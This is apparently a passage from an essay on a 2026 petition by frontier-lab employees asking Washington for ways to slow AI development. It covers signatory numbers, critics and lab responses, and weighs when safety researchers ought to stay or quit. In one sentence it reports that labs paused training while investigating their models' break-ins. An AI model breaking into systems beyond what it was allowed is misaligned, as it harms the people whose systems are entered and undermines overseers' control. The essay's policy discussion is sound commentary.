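The petition Pacing the Frontier, which appeared on 28 July 2026, was much larger. A copy made that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The petition asks the US government to support the technical and governance tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research across the frontier. The Decoder notes that it calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause.

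| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share | Senior names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Jakub Pachocki, Mark Chen |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Anca Dragan |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Shengjia Zhao |
| All others | 18 | 2% | John Schulman |

The total had reached 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's large share might mean that the most worried people have gathered there, as Hirschman would predict, but its employees also had the least reason to fear signing, because their chief executive signed.

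The signatories held different views on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Dylan Moore, who works on robots at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. They could all sign because the letter calls for a way to slow or stop development without saying when anyone should use it. Schulman said he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate.

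The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports three objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller rivals.

Sinofsky's objection is fair when applied to Amodei, who can slow Anthropic down, but not to a junior engineer without that power. Carlsmith's essay partly defends even Amodei. Some developers say they will press ahead whatever others do, so Anthropic could not get them to stop by stopping first. That is a reason not to stop alone, but it does not justify developing AI as fast as possible.

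Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported the next day that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026) backed the letter and called for mandatory rules.

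The effect on the race was smaller. Nolan writes that growing concern, including the letter, partly led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training while they investigated their models' break-ins. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Days later its chief scientist, Pachocki, who had signed the letter, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The Trump administration opposed restraints, and in early September it won the G20's support for guidelines favouring lighter regulation, The National reported.

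The letter commits its signatories to nothing if the government refuses. In Hirschman's terms, it is voice without a threat of exit, which helps explain why the companies could endorse it so easily. At least nine people on the July list had left their labs by the end of October, including three who were fired, but they left one or a few at a time. If the signatories had promised to stop work on the most capable models once, say, half of their lab's pretraining staff had made the same promise, the companies would have found the letter much harder to endorse.

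### One person's decision

Whether an employee should stay or leave depends mainly on what the job is, how easily the lab could fill it, what the person has already changed, and what would make them go. Two hypothetical employees at the same lab, Ana and Ben, both fear a catastrophe. Ana has spent three years testing models for dangerous capabilities on a team of eight. Ben joined seven months ago as one of 200 people who train new base models.

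If the lab is behaving recklessly, Ben makes matters a little worse whenever he does his ordinary work well. Ana's work may prevent harm, but the company can also cite her tests to justify a release she thinks is unwise.

Suppose that Ana's team finds eight of every ten serious flaws, that it would find six without her, and that managers fix half of what it reports. Her staying then gets one more flaw in ten fixed. That is still a good reason to stay, but it is far less than the eight she might claim credit for, and the benefit falls to zero if managers stop fixing what the team reports.

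If the lab could replace Ben in three months, his resignation would lose it three months of work from one person on a team of 200, or about 0.1% of the team's annual output. Since leaving would barely slow the race and staying would do little to make it safer, he should mostly ask what else he could do. The lab would lose much more if Ben led the team or knew something that few others did.

Researchers can best judge their influence by what they have already changed. Ana has persuaded her managers to delay a launch and to add a test. Ben has raised his worries twice and received only a polite reply each time. He may have more influence when he is senior, but he could give himself that reason to stay every year, as Hirschman's unhappy officials could.

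Safety researchers at frontier labs should decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell someone outside the company. Carlsmith says he would leave if he concluded that the job was a mistake, but by then the job may have changed the judgement he would rely on. His other condition, that he must be able to keep writing in public, is better because he would notice if it were no longer met. An Anthropic employee who had resolved to leave if the company dropped its pledge to pause would have known that the condition was met on 24 February 2026, when the company dropped it.

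Ana might decide in advance to leave if the lab releases a model after it fails a test that should block release under the lab's own policy, or if her managers stop her from taking a result to the board. Ben might leave if the lab lets AI systems train their successors without people checking each step. Telling a manager about these limits would turn them into a threat to leave, which strengthens voice. This is riskier for Ben because California's whistleblower law probably protects Ana's safety warnings as a tester but not his.

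On these facts, Ana should probably stay and review her record every six months. Ben should probably move to safety work or leave. Before he resigns, he has good reason to talk to his colleagues, because the lab could replace him in three months but could not easily replace 40 people like him.
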